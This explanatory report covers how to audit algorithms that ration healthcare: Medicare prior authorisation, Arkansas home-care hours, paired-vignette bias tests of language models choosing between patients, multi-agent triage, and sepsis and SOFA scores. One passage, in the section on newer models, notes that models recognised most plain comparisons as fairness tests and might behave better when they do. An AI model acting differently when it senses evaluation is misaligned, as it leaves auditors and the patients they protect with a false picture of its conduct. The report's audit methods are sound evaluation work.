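Denial rates are hard to compare. In Texas, 62% of requests got initial approval, and a doctor's review raised the figure to 84%, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The review therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. These 22 were not software errors if the software's job was to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. In Washington, the company Virtix denied more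 requests than it approved in the first three months, according to the EFF's records. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until it was, so Ohio's early approvals are not evidence about the AI.

The appeal figures need even more care, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona company, on 27 February after learning that it had sent no decision letters to patients or their doctors. Zyter said that the problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. Formal appeals also begin late. According to the National Law Review, a doctor whose request fails a second time can provide the treatment without approval and then appeal when Medicare doesn't pay. Patients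 who gave up on the treatment never reach that stage, and a wrong denial may have hurt them most.

Delays can cause harm even when no request is denied. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the EFF. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson cautions that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

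Members of Congress have asked for much of the data an audit would need. A June letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) requests, for each state, the distribution of waiting times, the numbers of requests approved, denied and dismissed, the main reasons for dismissal, and the appeal rate. The dismissal figures are useful because a company could lower its denial rate by dismissing requests as incomplete. The list would be even better if it included results by patient group and a random sample of denials that were not appealed. The Senate voted in July to keep the pilot, and it was still running in early December.

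### The Arkansas home-care hours

Arkansas Medicaid pays for helpers who visit older and disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. In 2016 the state began calculating the hours with an algorithm that sorts people into "Resource Utilization Groups" based on their answers to an assessment, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. People with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia faced cuts of 20 to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025) by the campaign group TechTonic Justice. A lawyer for the recipients told KHOZ that about half of them lost hours (*Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*).

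The size of the cuts doesn't prove that they were mistakes, since the nurses might have been too generous. The lawsuits produced better evidence. The Verge reported in 2018 that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. Faulty coding of cerebral palsy had also given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. An operator could find faults like these before launch by testing the algorithm on a few dozen invented patients whose correct hours are known.

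Yet the recipients won on another ground in May 2018, when a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given adequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018). The judge did not decide whether the algorithm correctly measured the needs of the programme's roughly 8,000 recipients. A federal official then told the state that it couldn't let nurses use their discretion instead, so a nurse who thought the hours were too low could not change them, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

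*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the campaigners' account of the later years, says that the replacement system found 30% of the people on the programme entirely ineligible and that many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over improper cuts and promised changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). An auditor should check whether each person's service continued during the appeal. Someone who loses their helper may have to enter a nursing home before the hearing, and if they then drop the appeal, the records will look as though they accepted the decision.

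Litigation can force an operator to release files it would never give a researcher, but auditors need to weigh court papers by type. A complaint contains allegations, and its named plaintiffs usually have more striking cases than most people affected. Testimony under oath and internal documents are much better evidence. A settlement often ends the case before anyone finds out whether the algorithm was wrong. Lawyers have since sued Nebraska over its own home-care algorithm, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, so more evidence from litigation may appear.

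### Testing whether a human decides

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, told BBC Science Focus that Medicare had denied his steroid injection three times, and that he then learned AI had made the decision. CMS says a clinician must review every denial. Both accounts could be true if the clinician took ten seconds to confirm the software's suggestion. "A human makes the final decision" can describe anything from a full reading of the file to a click, but an auditor can find out how thorough the review was.

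| Record | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each file | Longer for longer or more complicated files | A few seconds, whatever the file contains |
| Overrides | Reviewers catch most of the wrong recommendations | Reviewers miss obvious errors |
| Written reasons | Mention facts about this patient | The same sentence in hundreds of letters |
| Targets, pay and discipline | No connection with how often staff agree | Staff lose out when they depart from the recommendation |
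| Written authority | Reviewers can change the result themselves | Policy forbids it, as in Arkansas |

A low override rate proves little by itself, because a good algorithm would need few corrections. The auditor can learn more by adding invented patients with deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many of the errors the reviewers catch.

An experiment can measure how much the recommendation affects reviewers' decisions. The operator randomly selects half of new requests and hides the recommendation on those until the reviewer has decided. Suppose reviewers deny 20% of requests when they can't see the recommendation and 30% when they can. With 500 requests in each group, chance would rarely produce that gap, so about a third of the denials in the group with visible recommendations are due to the recommendation. Independent clinicians can then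 judge whether the extra denials were right.

Some companies avoid automatic denials by design. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the WISeR company in Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that its AI can only approve requests, and that a nurse or doctor reviews any it doesn't approve. This is a safeguard, but the software still determines who gets an immediate answer and who waits, so patients with thin or badly organised records may wait longer even if the reviewer eventually approves their requests. The auditor should compare the share of instant approvals by group, and the waiting times of everyone who was finally approved. Friese puts the tool's accuracy at 88%, but that figure is of little use unless we know how many of the mistakes were wrong approvals and how many sent a deserving patient to the slower queue.

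### The FairCare proposal

*FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid* (Yang, 2026) proposes making such checks routine for the private plans that manage care for many people on Medicaid. Before using AI for an important decision, a plan or its vendor would publish an impact statement describing the system's purpose, training population, known limits and results by group. The plan would update the statement every year. States could require this through their contracts with the plans, without waiting for Congress.

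Nurses would then lead audit teams that include data scientists, lawyers and a patient advocate. The teams would examine samples of cases, reasons for denial, overrides and outcomes by group. The nurses would judge whether decisions made clinical sense and whether the system was displacing professional judgement. Each team would publish a scorecard, and the state could suspend a system that failed. Yang estimates that a team would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year, or about 40 cents per Medicaid recipient. According to the memo, testing for bias against disabled people would be difficult because there is no equivalent of the surname-and-address method for estimating race.

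A patient who was denied care would get a plain explanation and could appeal to a clinician from outside the plan. The clinician would reconsider the case from the beginning and give a binding decision within 15 working days. The plan would have to report reversals to the audit team, and a pattern of reversals would trigger an audit.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works, but giving auditors override data and case samples would be a large improvement on what most of them get now. The trigger is its weak point, because a system whose patients seldom appeal would produce few reversals and might never set it off, even if most of its denials were wrong. The case samples could solve this if the rules required the team to draw some at random from denials that nobody appealed. Reviewing 100 of these denials would be enough to distinguish a system in which 5% of them are wrong from one in which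 25% are, and would cost $50,000 to $70,000 at Yang's price of $500 to $700 per independent review.

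## Testing language models that choose between patients

Most allocation algorithms turn a fixed list of inputs into a score. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can instead read descriptions of two patients and name the one who should get the place. It has no points table or short formula for an auditor to check, but the auditor can give it the same case thousands of times and change one word. This wouldn't work with a nurse, who would remember the case.

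### How to run a paired-vignette test

A vignette is a short written case. The auditor makes two versions that differ in one attribute that should not matter, and compares the model's decisions. For Joan Pratt's network, the steps would be:

1. Write a case in which two patients with the same illness, prognosis and expected benefit compete for the last place, using the instructions the network would really give the model.
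2. Give one patient the attribute, such as having donated money to the hospital.
3. Run the case many times, because most models generate their answers partly at random.
4. Swap the order of the two patients and run it all again.
5. Repeat with many different cases.

Suppose the model picks the donor in 60% of runs when the donor comes first and in 20% when the donor comes second. The effect of being a donor is

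$$\frac{p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}}}{2}-50\%=\frac{60\%+20\%}{2}-50\%=-10\text{ points}$$

The model favours whoever comes first, and being a donor counts against a patient. An auditor who always put the donor first would have seen the 60% and wrongly concluded that the model favours donors. If the model rates one patient at a time, for example with a triage level, the auditor subtracts one version's rating from the other's and averages the differences over the cases.

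The auditor also needs to know how often the model changes its answer when it is given the same case again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a measurement in which a clinical AI system changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% of pairs for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race alters 10% of a model's answers, but 9% change between identical runs anyway, the 10% is weak evidence of bias. Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so a lopsided split is evidence of bias even when few answers change.

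Running the same cases more times doesn't make up for having too few of them. With six cases, the strongest possible result is that all six move in the same direction, which would happen 2 times in 64 by chance if each direction were equally likely. Young and Matthews therefore treat about 3% as the lowest p-value that six cases can give.

An audit that uses names to signal race needs several names for each group and the same cases for every group. Mismatched cases can easily produce a false gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. In one of their side tests, rewording the instructions seemed to put job applicants with Black names about 0.4 points below those with White names on a five-point scale. The Black names had been assigned to weaker applications, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

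### Which attributes should not matter

A patient's donation is medically irrelevant to the condition of their heart. Other attributes are medically relevant only in some cases. Age can affect how long a benefit lasts, and homelessness can affect whether a nurse can find the patient. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used vignettes in which smoking had contributed to one patient's kidney disease or lung cancer, and others in which it would complicate recovery from a hip replacement. Smoking is a reason to expect a worse result in the hip cases, but in the kidney and lung cases it mainly raises the question of blame.

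Before running the test, the auditor should ask clinicians whether the attribute would change the expected benefit in each case. If it would not, any consistent change in the decision counts as bias. If it would, the auditor can drop the case or state the medical facts so that both versions have the same prognosis. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) took the first approach by restricting its test of sex to 118 emergency cases in which sex made no medical difference. Stating that the prognosis is equal works less well when the statement is hard to believe. If a model is told that a 90-year-old and a 60-year-old will benefit equally and still picks the younger one, it has failed to follow the instruction, but that choice might be right for two real patients.

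Two controls make the result easier to trust. The first changes something trivial, such as whether a case number is odd or even, to confirm that the model's choices stay the same. The second changes a fact that must matter, such as the chance that treatment succeeds, and should clearly affect those choices. This second control detects models that ignore both race and prognosis, which would pass a bias test but be useless for allocation.

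Even a well-designed test supports only a narrow conclusion. *Instability Floors* (2026) points out that swapping a descriptor shows how the model responds to the words, not what would have happened to the same patient with a different identity. Real patients of different races may also differ in how early a doctor referred them and how fully staff recorded their illness, and a one-word swap changes neither.

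### A forced choice

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) reports the largest test of a model as an allocator. On 8 October 2025, Gandhi and Balas gave a GPT-5 model from OpenAI 30,618 pairs of invented patients and had it pick one patient from each pair. The instructions said that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. There were seven scenarios, and in one of them the patients competed for a place with a hospital's complex-care team, much like Joan's programme. They varied eight attributes at once and used a regression to separate the effect of each.

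| Attribute | Compared with | Change in chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 points |
| Black | White | +16.3 points |
| Asian | White | +12.8 points |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 points |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 points |
| Major donor | Non-donor | −18.0 points |
| Friend of the institution's leader | No connection | −19.4 points |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | −19.5 points |

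This model treated rich and well-connected patients worse than others, whereas people often treat them better. But unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly work, so the model didn't simply favour the disadvantaged.

The model picked the first patient in 76.6% of pairs. Each pair appeared in only one order, so the researchers had to correct for this preference statistically. Showing every pair in both orders would have been cleaner. The paper's odds ratios also make the effects look larger than its probabilities do. The odds ratio of 8.07 for Black patients would mean an 89% chance of selection if the choice were otherwise even, but the probability averaged over both positions is 66.3%, mainly because the order determined many of the choices.

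Thirty thousand choices give precise estimates for these seven scenarios but are weaker evidence about other scenarios. The advantage for Black patients appeared in all seven, which is some reassurance that the finding generalizes.

The model had to choose one patient and could not declare a tie, propose a lottery or refer the decision to a doctor. When two patients were clinically equal, it therefore had to choose on some irrelevant basis. Gandhi and Balas accept that this probably exaggerates the effects. Their figures show what breaks a tie, but not how much clinical benefit the model would give up to favor a patient of a particular race or status. An auditor could measure that by improving one patient's prognosis in small steps and recording where the model switches its choice.

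### The same patients, asked twice

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) varied the clinical difference between patients. It tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment and person B had an 82.5% chance. Success would give either of them about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so A's expected benefit was half a QALY greater. Each model divided 100% between the two according to how strongly it recommended each. It was then asked the same question with one sentence added, for example that A had no dependents and B was a primary caregiver.

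In 16 of the 32 combinations of model and attribute, the size of the shift depended on whether the model's first answer was still in the conversation. The difference was largest for GPT-5-mini. Telling it that B was a caregiver raised the share of runs in which it recommended B by 81 percentage points when its first answer was included, but by 2.5 points when the researchers asked the two questions in separate conversations. DeepSeek's recommendations mostly shifted less when its first answer was included.

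Describing B as from a "marginalized" minority background, rather than a minority background, raised the share of GPT-5-mini's runs that switched to B from 61% to 92%. Sex made no meaningful difference to any of the four models. A larger clinical gap generally reduced the shifts, and the researchers saw no meaningful shift at a gap of five QALYs.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model treats the extra sentence as a hint because there seems to be no other reason to add it. That is plausible, but the models did not shift when the new sentence gave an odd or even case number, or when the researchers repeated the case word for word. When the researchers gave the favoured attribute to A instead, the recommendation tended to move towards A, most consistently in GPT-5-mini.

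An auditor should test the whole set-up, not only the model. Hospital records change all day as results and notes arrive. If Joan's network would keep one long conversation open and add each update to it, a test that starts a new conversation for each update could miss most of the problem.

### Teams of models

Developers increasingly divide a decision among several copies of a model, called agents, and have one check the others. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which patients competed for hospital beds. Each patient had a counterpart with the same condition who differed only in nationality, religion, body type or a clue such as phone brand. In one version, a single model made each decision and audited itself. In the other, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the results. Both versions used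 only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model.

Twins got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with the single model and 6.1% with the team, a difference that chance could easily explain. Arslan counts every such pair as biased, but doesn't report how often fully identical twins were treated differently, so some of these pairs may reflect randomness instead.

The team's advantage came from its separate auditors, which often objected to decisions, whereas the single model almost never objected to its own. But when the auditors could do only one review per time step, the share of biased outcomes they reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. They caught 85.7% of the biased outcomes they reviewed, compared with 81.6% when they had unlimited time.

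These percentages are consistent with the auditors reviewing only 21 of 32 biased pairs under pressure and catching 18 of those 21. The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance. The evidence that their judgement did not decline is weaker, because a moderate decline could go undetected in 21 cases. In a follow-up, the auditors prioritised decisions that denied treatment or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute, and coverage rose to 91.7% with no extra capacity.

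*Disparity Laundering*, from October 2026, gives a reason to doubt the second of those triggers. Wang and colleagues took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. They built each team from five copies of a single model (Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama 3.3). The copies answered separately, saw some of each other's answers over two rounds of debate, and passed their views to a final step that set the triage level. In a rerun with two of the models, the teams gave the Black and White versions of a patient different levels in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

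The researchers tried four patterns of communication: all-to-all, ring, chain and central hub. In all 20 combinations of model and pattern, Black patients on average got more urgent levels than White patients with the same case. Debate sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gap, and no pattern was reliably better.

The racial gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. At most, that is like moving seven patients in every 100 up one level. The evidence for the gap is that none of 60 repeat runs favoured White patients. Where hospital staff had recorded a triage level, the teams missed it by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. A hospital considering one of these systems should worry about that error first, because it is at least ten times the racial gap.

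Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding race from that step alone, barely changed the gap, because the earlier answers already reflected race. Telling every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The researchers preferred to give each of the five agents a different racial version of the patient. This narrowed the disagreement within the team by 67 to 94% when every agent read all the others' answers, but failed when the agents worked in a chain. Removing race from every agent's input was simpler and eliminated the gap by design, with almost no change in accuracy. That seems the better first step wherever race has no medical role, although names, addresses and other clues could still reveal a patient's race.

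### Newer models and other versions

The results above come mostly from models that were already behind the leading ones by autumn 2026. Gibson and colleagues briefly tested four newer models in the conditions that had produced the largest shifts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift, and GPT-5.4-mini shifted very little. They treat these tests as spot checks because they covered only two attributes.

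Vohra and Ravikiran ran a fuller test on five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated, approved or ranked people in hiring, lending and medical triage, and only the names signalled race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In triage, the ratings of Black and White patients differed by 0.003 points on a five-point scale. The triage rankings were less precise, so a shift of about a fifth of a position could have gone undetected.

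When Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on candidates who were identical apart from their names, the models tied them every time. This does not show that newer models have solved the problem Gandhi and Balas found, because the tests differed. Gandhi and Balas stated each patient's race and required the model to choose, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used names and allowed ties. Running the 2025 prompts on the newer models would show whether the results differed because of the models or the questions.

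When the researchers later asked the newer models what an earlier request had been for, the models described 89% of the plain side-by-side comparisons as checks for fairness or bias, but only 2% of the comparisons in which the candidates also differed in quality. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, so an auditor should mix the pairs into realistic lists of stronger and weaker cases.

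Aljohani (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, compared ten models on children's emergency cases and found that neither larger size nor medical training consistently made a model less sensitive to irrelevant details. The direction of a preference can also depend on the model. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, an emergency-triage study of older models, Llama 3.1 gave American Indian men more urgent levels than any other group, while two other models gave them the least urgent.

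The choice of model can affect treatment recommendations more than the patient's race or sex. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain treatment and found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction across the whole study. Yet the share of answers giving the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration. A hospital that updates its model may therefore change its allocation policy unintentionally. An audit report should name the exact version, settings and date, and the hospital should repeat the test after every update. Gandhi and Balas used a model name that pointed to OpenAI's latest chat version of GPT-5, so their results apply only to the version it pointed to on the day of the test.

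### A consistent model with the wrong goal

A model that passes every paired test may still put the wrong patients first. Hosseini and colleagues asked 12 models, some of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two people who needed the same kidney. One had no history of harmful behaviour, and the other had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before stopping. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient with no such history. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose a third option, which was to decide at random.

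The models agreed with people that the second patient was responsible for the behaviour, but rated it much less fair than people did to allocate the kidney on that basis. Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that either side is right. The models' answer would suit a transplant service that had decided to ignore past drinking, but not one that had decided to count it. An auditor therefore has to compare the models' answers with the service's written rule rather than with public opinion.

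Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found another preference that a bias test would miss. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 208 ethical dilemmas about rare diseases. Every model favoured options that stood for justice, which usually meant sharing resources equally and less often meant giving priority to those in greatest need. If a scheme is meant to help the sickest, a model that prefers equal sharing could treat every race alike and still fail to do that.

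Zhao and colleagues also report that the GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy when an individual, rather than a committee, was making the decision. But individuals and committees appeared in different cases, and the committee cases were mostly dilemmas about sharing resources. A paired test that changed only the decision-maker in each case would show how much of the difference is due to the decision-maker.

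Joan's network can test whether the model follows the network's goal by asking it to choose between patients of types P and Q, giving each one's percentage risk of admission with and without a nurse. P has the higher risk, but a nurse would reduce Q's risk more. If the instructions say to prevent the most admissions and the model keeps choosing P, it is ranking by risk. The auditor should then replace the percentages with ordinary clinical notes, since real records don't state how much each patient would benefit. A model that compares the percentages correctly may still fail to recognise from the notes that mix-ups with tablets are easier to fix than lung damage.

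### From invented patients to real use

None of these studies observed a hospital using a language model to decide who gets a scarce resource. The nearest evidence comes from emergency triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 past patients at a university hospital. Some models agreed moderately well with the doctors, but none agreed closely enough to work unsupervised. Because the study used past records, it could not show how staff would respond to the models' advice. Agreement with doctors is also a limited standard, since their decisions may be biased or wrong.

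Hospitals are already starting to use language models for other work. Young and Matthews cite a pilot in which 22 radiologists and trainees used one that ran on the hospital's own computers. A model bought for summarising notes could influence allocation if a busy coordinator asked it which of two patients to phone first. Nobody would have approved that use, and the chat history might be the only record of it. A hospital should therefore search its chat logs for such requests before declaring that it has no allocation model to audit.

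If a network plans to use a language model, it can first run the model on real referrals for a few months without showing staff the answers. The auditor can compare the model's choices with those of the current process and insert paired cases among the real ones. The network should also let the model return a tie and settle ties with a separate random draw, because a model that picks the first-listed name three times out of four can't be relied on to choose randomly.

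## What audits of clinical decisions can show that these audits cannot

Suppose Joan Pratt goes into hospital with a chest infection, and the hospital's software warns that she may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Her doctors test her blood, start antibiotics and watch her closely, and within a few days they have a fairly good idea whether the warning was right. No one can check her place in the care-management programme this way. Whether she does well or badly with the nurse's help, the result doesn't show whether the place should have gone to somebody else.

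### A sepsis warning at four health systems

Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the scores the software produced on real wards. Patients developed sepsis in 7,401 of the visits.

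The researchers used a published definition, Sepsis-3, as a reference standard to decide who had sepsis without relying on the model. A patient counted as having sepsis if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and recorded a clear worsening in the patient's organs at about the same time. The researchers then discarded every score from after that time, so late warnings did not count as successes.

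| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

In Michigan, the model flagged about 810 of 1,345 sepsis cases in time, missed about 540, and raised about 5,300 false alarms. A hospital in Ohio that copied Michigan's cut-off of 14 would have had far more alarms than it needed. This is one reason the researchers tell every hospital to run its own test.

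The researchers also checked whether the model's warnings gave doctors new information. When they counted only warnings that came before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a related blood test, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The old version of the model, running silently on the same patients, did worse at every site. Accuracy varied mainly with how common sepsis was in each group, and the researchers found no sign that the model worked especially badly for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity.

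### Steps with no equivalent in allocation

An auditor of Joan's network could copy much of this design, because the network's model predicts admissions and the records show who was admitted. But predicting admissions correctly doesn't determine who should get the place, whereas a correct sepsis prediction is close to the answer doctors want. The equivalent reference standard for allocating places would be a list of the patients who gained most from a nurse's help, which no hospital record contains.

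The sepsis researchers could also choose their cut-off, which they set to catch 60% of cases. A hospital that wanted to catch 80% could lower it and accept more false alarms, but Joan's network has only 300 places wherever it sets the cut-off. Her result depends on who else is on the list. If the network removed half the patients, she would move from 340th to about 170th and get a place. The same change to the sepsis study would not affect the remaining patients' results. An error in one patient's rank on the network's list therefore always affects somebody else, so the auditor has to examine the whole list.

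Attention can also be scarce. Staff would have to answer or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis developing in the next 12 hours. If nurses have time only for the highest scores, the warning becomes an allocation algorithm, as the scan score did once a queue had formed.

Almost everyone agrees that doctors should find sepsis early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. There is no such agreement about how to ration care, and even a shared aim can lead to opposite priorities. *Race and resource allocation* explains that during the pandemic, planners who wanted to save the most lives gave ventilator priority to the people most likely to survive and vaccine priority to those most at risk. When *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation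 of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same past patients, one put 4.3% in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups mostly contained different patients. No later test could show which guideline's assignments were correct.

Mistakes in clinical decisions are also easier to notice than mistakes in allocation. A patient with undetected sepsis gets visibly worse in front of hospital staff, and a false alarm usually ends with normal test results. But when a man narrowly misses a place in Joan's programme, he goes home, and if he is back in hospital in March, nobody connects this with his score from the previous summer. The auditor has to search for such mistakes, since neither patients nor staff are likely to report them.

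### SOFA as a description and as a rationing rule

The Sepsis-3 definition uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to measure how much a patient's organ function has worsened. American states chose the same score for their ventilator rationing plans, so its two uses show what each kind of audit can reveal.

SOFA scores breathing, circulation, liver, kidneys, platelets and consciousness from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. Its designers wrote in 1996 that its purpose was "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes this warning and cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used SOFA. Most of the policies put patients with low scores first, on the assumption that they were the most likely to survive.

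A standard clinical audit would check whether patients with higher scores die more often. They do, to a moderate extent. Among 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, Sherak and colleagues found an AUC of 0.81 for Black patients and 0.73 for White patients. The higher AUC for Black patients does not rule out a disadvantage for them, because an AUC calculated within one group only compares members of that group with each other. If a fault in the score added two points to every Black patient's total, the AUC for Black patients would stay the same, but they would all move down a shared priority list.

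An auditor has to compare death rates at equal scores to detect that kind of fault. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison using 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals. The table applies the priority groups from Pennsylvania's plan.

| Priority (SOFA score) | White patients in group | Black patients in group | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
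|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0–5) | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Second (6–8) | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Third (9–11) | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Last (12 or more) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The plan would have placed almost the same share of each race in each priority group, so an audit of those shares would have found little wrong. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* compared the priority scores of 1,127 patients at two hospitals and found no significant association with race. Miller and colleagues object that the study did not compare survival within the groups. In their own data, after adjusting for differences between hospitals, Black patients in the first and last groups were less likely to die than White patients in the same group.

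To count the people affected, they raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, which made the death rate among those who would get care the same for both races. In a severe shortage, with care only for the first group, this change would have given priority to 2,601 more Black patients, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, where only the last group went without care, it would have helped 379, or 2.3% of all Black patients but more than half of the 669 whom the plan would have refused.

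The 15.6% is probably too high, because the method matches average death rates instead of rates near the cut-off. The 2,601 patients are the Black patients who scored 6 or 7. By the study's counts, 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores and 16.6% of White patients who scored 8. On these unadjusted figures, SOFA overstated Black patients' risk near the cut-off by less than one point, so a two-point correction would have put some Black patients ahead of White patients with better chances of survival.

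The direction of the error is better established than its size. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients, and it would have wrongly kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the first group. Leaving out creatinine, the blood test that the old kidney equations adjusted for race, reduced the error. Switching to another score may not be enough, because *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two alternatives all overestimated deaths, especially among Black and Hispanic patients.

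### Why good prediction did not settle who should get a ventilator

In April 2020, six hospitals around Boston began scoring their intensive-care patients in case ventilators ran out. The state's system combined SOFA with points for other serious illnesses or, later, for a doctor's estimate of life expectancy. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the scores of 498 patients. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. A calibration test found no significant error in either group, so a clinical audit could reasonably have ended with these results.

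Yet 15.2% of Black patients were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients. Only 12 Black patients were in that group, and the difference barely reaches statistical significance. If the difference is real, it is probably because the Black patients arrived sicker. For instance, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. Riviello and colleagues argue that if racism made them sicker, a rule that puts sicker patients last adds to the harm, however accurately it predicts deaths. Someone who thinks a crisis plan should save as many people as possible could accept these figures and still keep the rule.

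The researchers also compared the score with a lottery among the 244 patients who had needed ventilators. With a shortage of 30 ventilators, the score led to 8 extra deaths and the lottery to 23. With a shortage of 140, the score led to 76 and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group, so abolishing the score would not have been an obvious remedy.

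Their simulation assumes that every patient refused a ventilator would have died. That is reasonable for patients whom doctors had put on ventilators as a last resort, and it makes the chance of surviving with a ventilator equal to the benefit of getting one. The assumption is much weaker for intensive-care beds, which many of the plans also covered. Some patients with low SOFA scores would recover on an ordinary ward, and a rule that puts them first could give beds to people who would have lived without one. The records can't show how many, because all these patients got intensive care.

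Age presents a similar problem. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals, choosing the sample so that 90% had COVID-19. In the test hospitals, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Adding age raised it to 0.62. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died.

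Many states removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal civil rights office. Hermsen and colleagues think it should be put back because it would save more lives. An auditor can estimate how many more, but the estimate won't settle whether a hospital may turn someone away for being old.

The planners could not have known in advance which predictor would work best. Age predicted death better than SOFA among Sherak and colleagues' COVID-19 patients, but worse among the intensive-care patients from before the pandemic. Sherak and colleagues also found no significant difference in death rates between Black and White COVID-19 patients with SOFA scores of 3 or more, so the error that Miller and colleagues measured may not have applied to the disease that the plans were for. Auditors can test a sepsis model on this month's patients, but they have to test a crisis plan on patients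 from ordinary times or from the last crisis, and none of the hospitals that Riviello's and Hermsen's teams studied ever had to ration.

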